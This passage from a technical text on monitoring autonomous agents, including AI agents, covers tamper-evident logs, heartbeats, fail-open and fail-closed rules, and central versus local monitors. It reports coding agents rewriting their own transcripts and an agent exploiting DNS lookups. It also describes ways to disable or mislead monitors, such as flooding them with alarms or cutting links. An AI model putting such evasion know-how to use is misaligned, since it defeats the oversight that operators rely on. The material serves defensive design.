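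Another principle is to keep a log that the agent cannot alter. Li and colleagues found that the coding agents wrote their own transcripts and that some could rewrite them. They recommend a log outside the agent that accepts new entries but no changes, and that links each action to the input that caused it. A hash function, which calculates a short fingerprint of any text, can make changes detectable. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, its fingerprint is

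hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Each fingerprint depends on all earlier entries, so changing one entry changes every fingerprint after it. A reviewer who has kept the latest fingerprint somewhere safe can detect the change. However, the fingerprints cannot show that an entry was true when it was written, or that every action was recorded. The gateway itself should therefore write each entry before it releases the action, so that a crash cannot leave a completed action unrecorded.

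The agent should have only one network path to the outside, and the equipment controlling it should not accept commands from the agent. Designers also have to consider less obvious channels, such as the DNS lookups that an agent exploited in OpenAI's September 2026 incident.

### Silence, false signals and lost contact

Perez warns in *Runtime Verification with Copilot and Ogma* that failures and delays in a monitor can affect other subsystems and threaten a whole mission.

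A monitor that raises no alarms may have crashed, or it may be working and have found nothing wrong. Monitors can send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that they are still running. But a monitor can keep sending heartbeats while it repeatedly reads the same old value. Engineers can detect this by occasionally giving the monitor a harmless test violation and checking that it raises an alarm. If they do this every hour, a broken monitor goes unnoticed for at most about an hour.

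A monitor may instead signal violations continuously. If its response is to land the drone, the drone can't fly until someone repairs or disconnects the monitor. The system could avoid this by ignoring a monitor after ten alarms in a minute, but an attacker could then disable the monitor by causing ten harmless alarms. Requiring two of three monitors to agree is safer if they don't share a flaw. Goodloe points out that several monitors may also detect violations at once and start conflicting responses. One might command a drone to climb away from another aircraft while a second commands it to land because its battery is low. Engineers therefore have to check the responses together as well as separately.

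Contact can also be lost while both the monitor and the agent are working, which looks to the agent just like a crashed monitor.

### Whether a missing signal should stop the agent

Designers must decide in advance what a remote agent does when the signals stop. If the agent stops too, it fails closed, and any radio problem interrupts its work. Letting it continue, or fail open, allows an attacker to remove the protection by cutting the link.

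The number of missed heartbeats that triggers a stop also matters. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second and its ground station sends it one heartbeat a second, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost.

| Missed heartbeats before stopping | Unnecessary stops in continuous flight | Distance flown without contact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 9 a day | 30 m |
| 3 | About one every 12 days | 45 m |
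| 5 | About one every 320 years | 75 m |

Radio losses are rarely independent, so waiting for five heartbeats instead of two may help less than it appears to. If a hill blocks the signal for ten seconds, the drone stops under all three settings.

Stopping is a good default when it is safe and does little harm to the mission. Goodloe suggests that an inactive state may suit a robot, depending on its surroundings. A rover that stands still loses time but is usually in no danger. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a spacecraft that shuts down its engine during a landing will crash. These agents need a fallback that works without contact, such as flying a stored route home under the control of an onboard monitor.

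When an AI agent's monitor fails, blocking a single action is often acceptable. Li and colleagues tested how two permission monitors based on language models responded to five kinds of failure, including empty replies and dropped connections. Both monitors blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries.

Permission that expires is a compromise between the two rules. Suppose a gateway gives a fleet permission to issue refunds of up to $100 a minute for five minutes at a time. If contact with the central monitor fails, the fleet can keep working through a short interruption but can pay out at most $500 before it must stop. A longer permission would let the fleet work through longer interruptions, but it would also allow larger losses.

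A lost connection can also make it unclear whether an approved action took place. *Agenra* counts an approved attempt against the agent's quota even if the outcome is unknown. The agent may lose some of its quota this way, but it cannot exceed the limit by repeating a payment that had already gone through.

### One target or many installations

Under a "no signal means stop" rule, a failed central monitor stops every agent that depends on it, while a failed local monitor stops only one. An attack on a central monitor also has wider effects. Anderson warned in 1972 that concentrating data and control in one place makes a computer a uniquely attractive target. A gateway that holds every agent's credentials is such a target, and keeping passwords there instead of with the agents increases the damage if someone breaks in.

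A central monitor is easier to defend, however, because specialists can concentrate on one installation and keep it away from the agents. Distributed monitors are more numerous, and each is closer to the agent it watches, often on the same machine. Suppose a fleet has 100 agents, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one monitor in a year. With a central monitor, there is a 1% chance that all 100 agents lose their protection. If each agent has its own independent monitor, the chance that at least one agent loses protection rises to 63%, but it is very unlikely that many do. If all the local monitors run the same program, though, a single flaw may expose the whole fleet.

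An attacker who controls one monitor can also use it to mislead the rest. Anderson noted that computers in a network generally accepted each other's messages as valid, so an attacker who controlled one of them might compromise the entire network. Distributed monitors therefore have to authenticate their messages and, for important verdicts, tolerate a member that sends false messages.

Local monitors are also harder to update. If a new rule fails to install on 1% of 1,000 local monitors, ten agents continue under the old rule. During the update, monitors that reach verdicts jointly may be checking different versions of the same property. A central monitor needs only one update, but a faulty update affects every agent immediately. With local monitors, engineers can reduce that risk by trying the update on a few first.

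### Privacy and local processing

Pervasive monitoring collects information about people as well as machines. On an aircraft, this includes the pilot's behaviour. In a smart home, readings from each room can reveal when someone is asleep or away. An AI agent's transcript may contain customer records, private messages and passwords. Li and colleagues found that after an agent's saved note was deleted, its text remained in the session transcript. Deleting a file may therefore leave a copy in the monitoring data.

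Local processing reduces how much data the central monitor has to collect. In the example of ten customer-service agents with a joint refund limit of $1,000 a day, each local monitor can check the customer's details and send only the refund amount. The central monitor can still enforce the daily limit, and anyone who breaks into it would get refund amounts without names or messages.

Sending less data also limits what the central monitor can detect. If it receives only refund amounts, it cannot link refunds that one customer has obtained from three different agents. The local monitors could add a code for each customer, calculated with a secret key that the central monitor does not have. The same customer would have the same code everywhere, so the central monitor could find repeated refunds without receiving the customer's name. It could still build a history for each code, which might be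 enough to identify some people.

Investigators may need the full record after an alarm. Local monitors can store it for a limited period, say 30 days, and release it only when someone has a reason to examine it. A record on the agent's machine is easier for the agent to alter, but the local monitor can regularly send the record's latest fingerprint to the central monitor. The central monitor can then detect later changes to the record without receiving its contents.
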